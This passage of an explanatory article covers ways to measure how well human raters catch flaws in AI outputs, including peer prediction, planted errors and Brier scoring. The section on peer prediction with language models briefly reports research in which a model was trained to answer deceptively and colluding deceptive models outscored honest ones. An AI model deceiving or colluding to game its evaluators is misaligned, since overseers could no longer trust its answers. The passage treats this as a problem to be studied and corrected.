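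The rule cut the majority's errors by 48% on state capitals and by 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also asked 25 dermatologists to judge photographs of 80 skin lesions whose true diagnosis was known from biopsies. In this and every other study, the rule's verdicts agreed with the truth more closely, as measured by kappa, than those of any other method they tried.

In the experiment closest to the problem of rare flaws, gallery professionals and students guessed the market prices of 90 artworks. Because everyone knew that expensive works are uncommon, most people guessed low, and voting made this worse. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

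These are good results, but some of the questions unusually favoured the rule. The capitals questions always named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital. For the general knowledge test, the researchers balanced the questions so that majorities in a pilot study had been wrong on about half of them. The rule has fewer errors to correct when most raters are usually right.

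### What the rule does with a lone flag

The rater from the earlier example flags 7.8% of outputs when one in twenty is flawed. Suppose her colleagues are as good as she is, their errors are independent, and everyone knows these rates. If they all use Bayes' theorem to predict each other's verdicts, the rule calls an output flawed whenever more than 7.8% of the panel flag it. This works well in a panel of thousands, where about 80% would flag a flawed output and about 4% would flag a sound one.

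In a panel of twelve or fewer, however, a single flag is more than 7.8% of the votes, so the rule treats every lone flag as correct. With three such raters, it would be wrong for about 96% of those flags.

In a large panel, the rule errs in the other direction. Suppose one rater in a hundred sees a flaw that the others miss, and about four of the others flag the output for mistaken reasons, as they would a sound one. Five flags are fewer than the panel expected, so the rule passes the output. The result doesn't depend on whether the dissenter is right in either case.

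A developer might do better by asking a larger panel about her specific objection. People who misread a proof rarely pick the same line by chance, so the expected support for an objection to one particular step should be close to zero unless the objection has merit. Support from a few informed raters could then be enough to exceed that expected level.

The raters who spot the flaw would also need to know that they are a minority. In the example with 30% flags, the flaggers expected only 23.8% of the panel to agree with them. If they had forgotten how hard the subject is for others and expected 80% to flag the gap, the average expectation would have been 32%, more than the 30% who did, and the rule would have passed the flawed proof.

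### Paying people to predict a better panel

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring people only on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into separate teams, and each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to work carefully and reach the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

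In the first of its two studies, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

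The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error across the full range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, the main measure, the two scoring methods did about equally well, and both beat the control group. Across the full range, scoring on real outcomes was slightly but significantly better. Reciprocal Scoring therefore seems to motivate people nearly as well as scoring them on the truth. But everyone could look up much the same public information, so the study does not show what happens when one person notices something the panel has missed.

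For the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters in the summer of 2020. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die from COVID-19, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under policies that were never adopted, so the right answers for those policies will never be known. The teams had no contact with each other, yet their estimates of how many lives the policies would save in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83.

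Some of the rankings also agreed with later research. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of 114 European areas found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the studies may have looked at less strict orders.

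The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 were reported. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the real number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

### Why Reciprocal Scoring can pay a rater to hide a flaw

If a rater finds a gap in a proof, she may be 95% sure that it is fatal but expect the other team to miss it and give the proof a 10% chance of being flawed. If her payment falls as the squared difference between her estimate and theirs grows, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 10%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will find the gap and also report 95%, her best report is the probability-weighted average, about 36%. In both cases she earns more by understating her confidence that the proof is flawed, and the developer never learns about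 the gap.

Karger and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language and has an incentive to ignore it if nobody else will have seen it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance of seeing a subtle flaw, all 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Even if one of them finds it, she has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

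Their mathematical model does give forecasters a reason to be honest, because it assumes they care about the truth as well as the prize. Each forecaster reports a compromise between her own estimate and what she expects the others to report. In the model these are the same number, because she has a single unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to expect the others to err in a particular direction. A rater who recognises a shared blind spot does have such a reason. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and gives the other team the same 30% chance, she will report about 65%.

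After the second study, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the average difference at only 15%. This is reassuring for estimates of deaths, but less so when only one rater flags a flaw, because the gap between what she believes and what she expects others to report can be very large.

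### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their subjects are all AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about human raters.

The method involves three roles. A "source" model answers a question, and an "expert" model, which can be much weaker, uses that answer to predict what a "target" model said. The source's score is

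ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict a less informed one, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Participants do not have to make predictions, as they do under the surprisingly popular rule.

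In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly worked less well.

As an evaluation method, peer prediction also exposed deceptive answers best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its predictions more.

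The scores were much less reliable as a measure of correctness. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, it was 0.19 when the expert model had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label produces low correlations, but this does not explain the negative ones.

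The theoretical guarantee covers honesty but not accuracy, so a participant who honestly gives a wrong answer still satisfies it. If all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, no participant can expect to gain by misreporting while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, if the pool is large and the priors come from the same population and differ only within a limit.

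To use this method with human raters, a developer would need them to write out their reasons, because the experiments scored full explanations, typically of 300 to 1,000 words. The expert model would have to be able to infer from one rater's objection how the others are likely to judge. Most raters would have to be honest, and enough flaws would have to be visible to more than one rater.

The earlier figures show why. For a panel of equally good raters, an expert model that sees only verdicts would predict a 92% chance that a colleague passes an output, and a 57% chance after seeing that the rater flagged it. If the colleague does pass it, the rater scores ln(0.57/0.92), or −0.48. Had she passed it too, she would have scored about +0.03. On ordinary outputs, her gains offset these losses, because a colleague agrees with 43% of her flags and she scores about +1.7 for each. When only she can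 see a flaw, no colleague agrees, so she loses points whenever she flags it.

If her written reason explains the flaw and why her colleagues will overlook it, a good expert model might assign a higher probability to them passing the output, which would make her score positive. The score would be tiny, though, because that probability was already high. An increase from 92% to 98% would give her a score of about 0.06.

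### Collusion and shared mistakes

Peer prediction is easier to cheat than scoring against real outcomes, because raters can arrange to agree. Karger and colleagues worry that friends on opposite teams might coordinate their forecasts and skip the work. They recommend keeping team membership secret and comparing each forecaster with more than one other team.

The Bayesian Truth Serum discourages a single rater from lying about her expectations, but two raters can still cheat it by colluding. Suppose two friends on a panel of 20 agree to flag a sound proof, and both correctly predict that 10% of the panel will flag it. The other 18 pass the proof and expect about 5% of the panel to flag it. Each friend scores about +0.66 for the flag and loses nothing on the prediction. The proof also counts as flawed under the surprisingly popular rule.

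A dishonest majority can do more damage. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments with four participants, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much weaker expert, honest models still scored higher in some of these cases, but the theorems do not cover collusion.

Raters can produce the same pattern without meaning to. Suppose that 30% of a panel learned from a textbook that states a theorem with an unnecessary condition. They flag a correct proof for omitting the condition, and since they know that few people use the book, they expect to be a minority. The others don't know the book and expect hardly any flags. The rule then selects the 30%'s answer, which is wrong even though they are confident, specific and aware that most people disagree with them. If the others had known about the textbook,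 they would have expected those flags, and the flags would not have been surprisingly popular.

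## Experiments with planted flaws and withheld answers

A tester who already knows which outputs are flawed can measure a rater's accuracy directly. Suppose the tester takes 100 proofs that specialists have checked line by line, breaks a step in 40 of them, and gives all 100 to a rater without saying which 40. The tester can then calculate the rater's sensitivity (the share of broken proofs she flags) and specificity (the share of intact proofs she passes). Her verdicts aren't scored against her colleagues' opinions, so she isn't penalized for catching flaws they miss. The same method works when better-qualified experts write an answer key and withhold it from her.

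It is harder to be sure that an output is sound than that it is flawed. If the specialists overlooked a gap in one of the 60 unaltered proofs and the rater finds it, the tester will count a correct flag as a false alarm. The tester should therefore ask the rater where each flaw is, give her credit on a broken proof only if she points to the broken step, and have someone check her other flags before marking them wrong.

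Planted flaws can also test a rater whom nobody believes when she alone flags a flaw. Suppose she keeps reporting that proofs swap two limits without justification. The tester plants 20 flaws of this kind, and she finds 16 while two colleagues find one each. The colleagues evidently miss a kind of flaw that she can usually detect. Suppose also that 5% of the outputs in a batch contain such a flaw, and that she passes 96% of sound outputs while each colleague passes 98%. A flag from her alone is then right about half the time. If her colleagues were as good as she is at finding these flaws, it would be right only 4% of the time.

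Twenty planted flaws are too few to reliably distinguish a rater who catches 80% of flaws from one who catches 60%. If each rater is tested on a separate set of 20, the weaker one will score at least as well about 11% of the time. With 80 flaws each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

### Tests of journal reviewers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors since the 1990s. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a fictitious report of a drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who correctly recommended rejection found only 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% among those who recommended acceptance.

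Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). On average, the 221 reviewers who took part commented on two of the eight.

Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). The journal removed the original authors' names from three altered trial reports containing nine major errors and asked 607 reviewers to assess them, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine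 major errors, or roughly 30%.

If three reviewers each find 29% of the major errors independently, together they will miss about 36% of them. About 68% of the errors they do find will have been noticed by only one reviewer. An editor who acted only on criticisms that at least two reviewers shared would therefore discard most of the correct ones.

The BMJ figures also suggest that some reviewers are better than others. In the report where reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. The extra spread must come from differences in skill, effort or both. But luck still accounts for about half of the variance in this calculation, so a score out of nine is not a reliable way to choose between reviewers.

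Training did little to help. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a workshop or a self-taught package, which had only a slight effect on the number of errors they detected. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. Workshops, self-taught packages, mentoring and feedback had no overall effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although results varied considerably between trials. The interventions were all fairly modest, so longer training could still help.

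Reviewers' credentials are also weak evidence of how well they review. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most background variables, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings. But *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that a background in statistics or epidemiology predicts higher ratings, so the question is not settled. Editors may also give high ratings to thorough, well-written reviews that miss the main error. *Problems with Peer Review* proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would measure what they find.

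### Early experiments with AI

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study how people can supervise an AI system that outperforms them. It builds on Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal. Researchers choose a task on which the AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the system without the experts, who take part only at the end, to judge how well they did.

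In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had an answer key. One group answered exam questions, and another answered questions about a long story after only five minutes to read it. On the exam questions, people who could chat with an AI assistant scored 75%, compared with 57% for people working alone and 66% for the assistant alone using its best method. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which made the task easier than supervising a system when nobody knows the answer. A test of raters should withhold the answers until the end, because raters who see them earlier may learn what the tester is looking for.

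Each group began with five people, one of whom scored far higher without AI help than the other four (84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the story). Bowman and colleagues dropped both high scorers from the results because the design requires people who know less than the AI system. They could not entirely rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. An answer key and 100 questions were enough to identify both people, but without the key they would have looked like people who often disagreed with their group.

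OpenAI used planted flaws to develop CriticGPT, an AI model that reviews computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

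Contractors then reviewed code that someone else had altered. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per review, but the AI critics still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. So a rater who misses a planted flaw may have been able to see it but stopped looking too soon. A tester could ask her to reread the output to see whether she finds more.

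McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that raters had reported during ordinary work. These were more natural than the planted bugs but typically easier for people to spot, as expected, since a person had already spotted each one. A test built only from flaws that ordinary raters reported would contain none that they all miss, so a rater who can find such flaws would have no chance to show it.

### Expert performance on known flaws

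*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long answers and arguments, with expert notes on the flawed ones. Some of the flaws are planted. For 191 difficult science questions, experts reviewed wrong solutions written by AI and revised most of them, aiming to fool a non-expert with internet access. For programming problems, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept only the altered programs that failed a test. Other flaws are the AI systems' own mistakes, such as those in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions.

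The table shows how well human experts did on some of this material. The last column is the share of flawed items for which the expert described the error given in the key. Some figures come from small samples, such as the 39 flawed sentences about surgery. Recchia and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive result, so their specificity is called sensitivity here.

| Material | Who judged it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Same error described |
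|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | One programmer | 98% | 99% | Not measured |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | One expert | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Sentences about law | One expert | 82% | 96% | 59% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% | 92% | 34% |

The programmers did well, but a clinician working alone missed more than half of the wrong medical answers. Recchia and colleagues had mostly chosen exam questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the set was unusually hard. The answer key may also account for some of these misses, because the exam is based on American practice and many of the project's clinicians worked in the UK. The researchers kept a question for the comparison only if at least one of two earlier clinicians had agreed with the key.

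In the legal material, the expert flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but described the recorded error in only 59%. Some of the flags without a matching description were probably right for the wrong reason. In other cases, the expert may have found a second real error, or described the recorded one in different words and the AI model that compared the explanations missed the match. A developer who counted only correct verdicts would give all of these flags full credit.

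The key for the legal, surgical and Lojban sentences has a more serious limitation. Three reviewers read each legal sentence and two read each of the others. Recchia and colleagues counted a sentence as flawed only if at least two reviewers reported a problem, and they excluded from the test, as ambiguous, the 890 sentences (18% of the total) that only one reviewer flagged. This makes the key more dependable, but some of those 890 flags may have been correct, and a rater who would have agreed with them gets no credit.

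Recchia and colleagues handled flaws flagged by only one rater differently in another part of the project, which used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. In most cases, only one of two programmers noticed a fault. The researchers used that programmer's comments as the answer key, and the other programmer's comments matched it in only 26% of cases. Two programmers therefore rarely reported the same subtle fault, but the comparison does not establish which of them was right.

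### The effect of seeing an AI's answer first

A withheld answer key can also reveal that a rater's accuracy comes from something other than finding flaws. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell when an AI system was wrong about law, surgery or Lojban. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

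GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers unread would have scored slightly higher while catching none of its errors, a sensitivity of zero. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. This also happened among participants who could earn a $15 bonus per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

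Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches. Their average was also 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the two main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues recruited its members separately instead of assigning them at random. Still, the result suggests that seeing an AI system's answer can make good and bad raters look alike. Testers trying to find good raters should have them record a verdict before they see anyone else's.

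In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the AI system. These participants were more accurate when the system was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers stress that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tried.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, each from 1 to 5, before seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. The experts then reported how far they agreed with the AI. The researchers had secretly changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, and kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

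The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores (their sensitivity) and with 10% of the scores that were approximately right (a specificity of 90%). They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Even after scoring the videos themselves, they accepted or were undecided about the other 45% of the four-point errors. These figures pool all the experts. A single expert's catch rate of 44% on 26 errors would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

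One researcher decided which scores were right after reading the AI's comments, so the answer key is not independent of the AI. Dong and colleagues got nearly the same results when they instead used averages of the experts' first ratings.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Planted flaws can also help a tester estimate how many natural flaws a rater missed. Suppose the tester plants 20 flaws in a batch of outputs. The rater finds 15 of them, along with 30 natural flaws that somebody then confirms. She found three quarters of the planted flaws. If she also found three quarters of the natural ones, the batch contains

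30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40 natural flaws

and she missed about 10. Software engineers call this method error seeding. The estimate is rough, because a rater who finds 15 of 20 flaws could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 53% to 89%, which gives between 34 and 56 natural flaws. It also depends on someone confirming her finds. If 6 of the 30 were mistakes, the estimate would fall to 32.

With two raters, the tester can make an estimate without planting anything. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. Suppose one rater finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second rater found 12 of the first rater's 30 flaws, or 40%. If he found 40% of all the flaws, then his 20 finds imply a total of

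30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 flaws

Together, the raters found 38 different flaws (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain unseen. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 67 if the raters had 9 finds in common or 40 if they had 15.

Like the simpler statistical models, the method assumes conditional independence, and a shared blind spot violates that assumption. Suppose the outputs contain another 30 flaws of a type that neither rater can see. The raters still report 30 and 20 flaws with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 50. But the true total is now 80, and the raters have missed 42 flaws instead of 12.

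The estimate of the total number of flaws can be too low even if the raters can see every type of flaw, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If both raters have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 20% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones, they will find 24 each on average, with about 17 in common. The estimate would then be about 33 flaws, when there are actually 50. If one rater mostly checks calculations and the other mostly checks definitions, they will find fewer of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

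All 12 experts in the EduPanel study initially missed the same error. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and they accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake.

A third rater with different training can help, as in the statistical models. If there are 50 flaws, the first two raters have found 38 of them, or 76%, and should have found about 76% of the flaws she finds. Suppose she reports 24 confirmed flaws and they had found only 12 of those. The same calculation now gives 38 × 24 ÷ 12, or 76 flaws, which is much closer to the true total of 80. The tester can also plant flaws of a type that the raters might be overlooking, if someone can think of that type.

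### Limits of planted flaws, and how to reduce them

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In the seeding example, the rater found 75% of the planted flaws. If she found only half of the natural flaws, her 30 finds were out of 60, and she missed 30 instead of 10.

Editing an output to plant a flaw can also leave traces that reveal the edit. McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size, so the alterations were at least partly detectable. A tester can make such traces useless to raters by also editing the correct outputs, for example by rewording a step without breaking it. A rater who flags passages because they look edited will then raise false alarms.

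A more fundamental problem is that testers can plant only the flaws they can imagine, and they tend to keep the ones that are easy to verify. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors if the experts had no clear consensus or if spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made their answer key more reliable, but it also removed errors that only a specialist would catch. One remedy is to include natural errors discovered after publication. Another is to ask the rater being tested to plant some flaws of the type she claims to see, and have independent specialists confirm them before her colleagues look for them. If her colleagues miss these flaws, their failure to notice the other flaws she flags is weaker evidence against her, although she still has to show that those flags are right.

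Raters may also search harder when they expect a test. While preparing the medical questions for *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians partway through that GPT-4 had got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician agreed with GPT-4's answer on 69% of the questions before the announcement and 58% after it, while that clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who shared a second set of judgements, hardly changed. This is only suggestive, because the questions differed before and after the announcement, but it fits the idea that some people check more carefully once they expect mistakes.

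A developer can reduce this effect by telling raters in general terms that some outputs contain planted flaws, then mixing those outputs into ordinary work without saying when. The developer can also compare how often a rater flags unaltered outputs during a formal test and during an ordinary week. If she flags them much more often during the test, her measured sensitivity is probably higher than her usual sensitivity.

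People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reading a proof takes far longer than glancing at an image, so the effect may be smaller or larger for raters of AI outputs. But a rater who does well on a test where half of the outputs contain planted flaws may do worse on routine work, where perhaps one output in twenty is flawed.

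A test that plants flaws at the rate at which they occur naturally takes a lot of rater time. At 5%, a test with 40 planted flaws needs 800 outputs, or about 670 hours of work if each takes 50 minutes, as the code reviews at OpenAI did. Adding planted flaws to work that the rater is already doing takes much less extra time. If she reads 20 outputs a day, one planted flaw a day gives the tester 40 results in eight weeks. The added flaws make flaws more common than usual, which may keep her more alert, so her measured sensitivity may not last if the tester stops planting them.

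## Scoring raters when the truth arrives late

Planted flaws test raters on errors that a tester thought of. Errors that AI systems make on their own can come to light later, perhaps months after a rater has judged the output, when a specialist rebuilds a proof or a program fails in use. A developer can then score the rater's judgement if she recorded it before the error was found.

The procedure has three steps:

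1. Before anyone knows the answer, the rater records how likely she thinks it is that the output is flawed, and why.
2. The developer decides, also in advance, what will count as verification.
3. When the verification arrives, the developer scores the recorded probability and checks the reason.

Without a dated record, a rater can later remember a vague unease as a flag. The record should include her reason for the flag, because a proof she flagged for swapping two limits may instead turn out to have a sign error somewhere else, and she deserves no credit for finding that error.

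Developers need to set the criterion early because a later choice can turn a rater's good record into a bad one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat published studies with new data. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success, so a prediction that most of the studies would replicate could be right or wrong depending on the definition. For proofs, a developer might decide that a flag is right if two specialists confirm the gap within a year, and state whether a repairable omission counts. The developer also needs a rule for outputs still unsettled at the deadline.

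### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the output is flawed and 0 if it is sound:

(p − y)²

Lower is better. If a rater gives an output an 80% chance of being flawed, she scores 0.04 if it is flawed and 0.64 if it is sound. Her overall score is the average across outputs. (Some researchers double these numbers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*.)

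A rater gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 80%, her expected score is 0.16 if she says so, 0.20 if she says 100% and 0.25 if she says 50% (lower is better). Reciprocal Scoring can instead reward her for reporting what she expects other people to say.

A rater who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* uses this score as the baseline for a competition to predict which studies would replicate, and none of the ten teams beat it in the first round. But this baseline is far too easy to beat when flaws are rare. If 5% of outputs are flawed, a rater who reads none of them and gives each a 5% chance of being flawed scores 0.0475.

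Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a standard way to split the score:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always reports the base rate, here 0.0475. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate flawed outputs from sound ones. The rater from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, can get very different scores for the same flags:

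| What the person reports | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| The rater: 100% for flags, 0% for passes | 0.0186 | 0.0181 | 0.0480 |
| The rater: 51% for flags, 1% for passes | 0 | 0.0181 | 0.0294 |

If a rater claims certainty about her flags when only about half of them are right, she can score slightly worse than someone who read nothing. Her overconfidence doesn't make the flags less informative, and a developer who knows how often they are right can correct the probabilities himself. But he can't make up for poor discrimination, the ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, so when looking for someone who sees subtle flaws, he should look at discrimination separately from the total score.

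Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that forecasters can improve a plain Brier score by waiting for more information. A rater could likewise wait until objections start to circulate. Giving all raters the same outputs and deadline prevents this, and also stops them from improving their averages by choosing easy outputs.

### The flaws that nobody looks for

Verification bias arises when the rater's verdict determines whether anyone checks an output. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the rater flags 78, and specialists confirm 40 of the flags. If they check nothing else, those 40 are the only known flaws, and she appears to have caught every one. The 10 flaws she missed are among the 922 outputs she passed.

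A random check of 100 of the passed outputs would find about one of the missed flaws. The developer then scales up, since each flaw found stands for 9.22 in the whole group:

| Missed flaws found in the 100 checks | Estimated total missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 81% |
| 2 | 18 | 68% |

The check has nearly a one in three chance of finding none of the flaws she missed, so 100 checks are too few to estimate her sensitivity well. The developer can do better by also checking every output that she passed and a colleague flagged. If the colleague is equally good and errs independently, about 44 more checks should find 8 of the 10 missed flaws. The random check is still needed to find flaws that both of them missed.

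Breast cancer screening shows how large the bias can be. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) studied 54,808 Danish women whose mammograms two radiologists had each read independently. The first reader had flagged 370 of the 416 cancers that the screening found, or 89%. But a national pathology register showed another 162 cancers found within two years after the screening, and the first reader had flagged only 9 of those. Across both groups of cancers, sensitivity was 66% for the first reader, 62% for the second and 72% for their joint decisions.

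### Too few cases, and lucky winners

To measure a sensitivity near 0.80 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 61 flawed outputs

If 5% of outputs are flawed, finding 61 flawed ones means checking about 1,230. The same checked outputs can be used to score every rater who judged them.

Precision takes much less checking to measure than sensitivity, because it depends only on the outputs the rater flagged. About 96 checked flags are enough to measure a precision near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If the developer mainly wants to know whether to believe the rater's lone flags, he can check a random sample of those and measure her sensitivity later.

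Seeing whether an AI model improves after training on a rater's judgements is a weak substitute for checking those judgements. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the trained model's performance is a delayed and noisy proxy for any one person's work, because training mixes many people's judgements. The paper covers preferences between answers, where there may be no right answer, but the mixing problem also applies to flags.

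A developer who picks the best of many raters may also pick someone who was just lucky. A rater who guesses on 10 items with even odds has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least 9 right. If 95 of 100 raters are guessing and the other five are skilled enough to be right 70% of the time, then on average 1.0 guessers and 0.75 skilled raters will get at least 9 right. A rater with that score is therefore more likely to be a guesser. Testing the selected raters on new items will expose most of the lucky ones, provided that the developer doesn't combine the new results with those used to select them.

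### Forecasters

The largest test of whether accurate forecasters stay accurate comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and military conflicts. Each year, the project called the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them into elite teams. Schuler and colleagues analysed data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions over four years.

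The superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the next year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on a book by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also mentions some regression to the mean.

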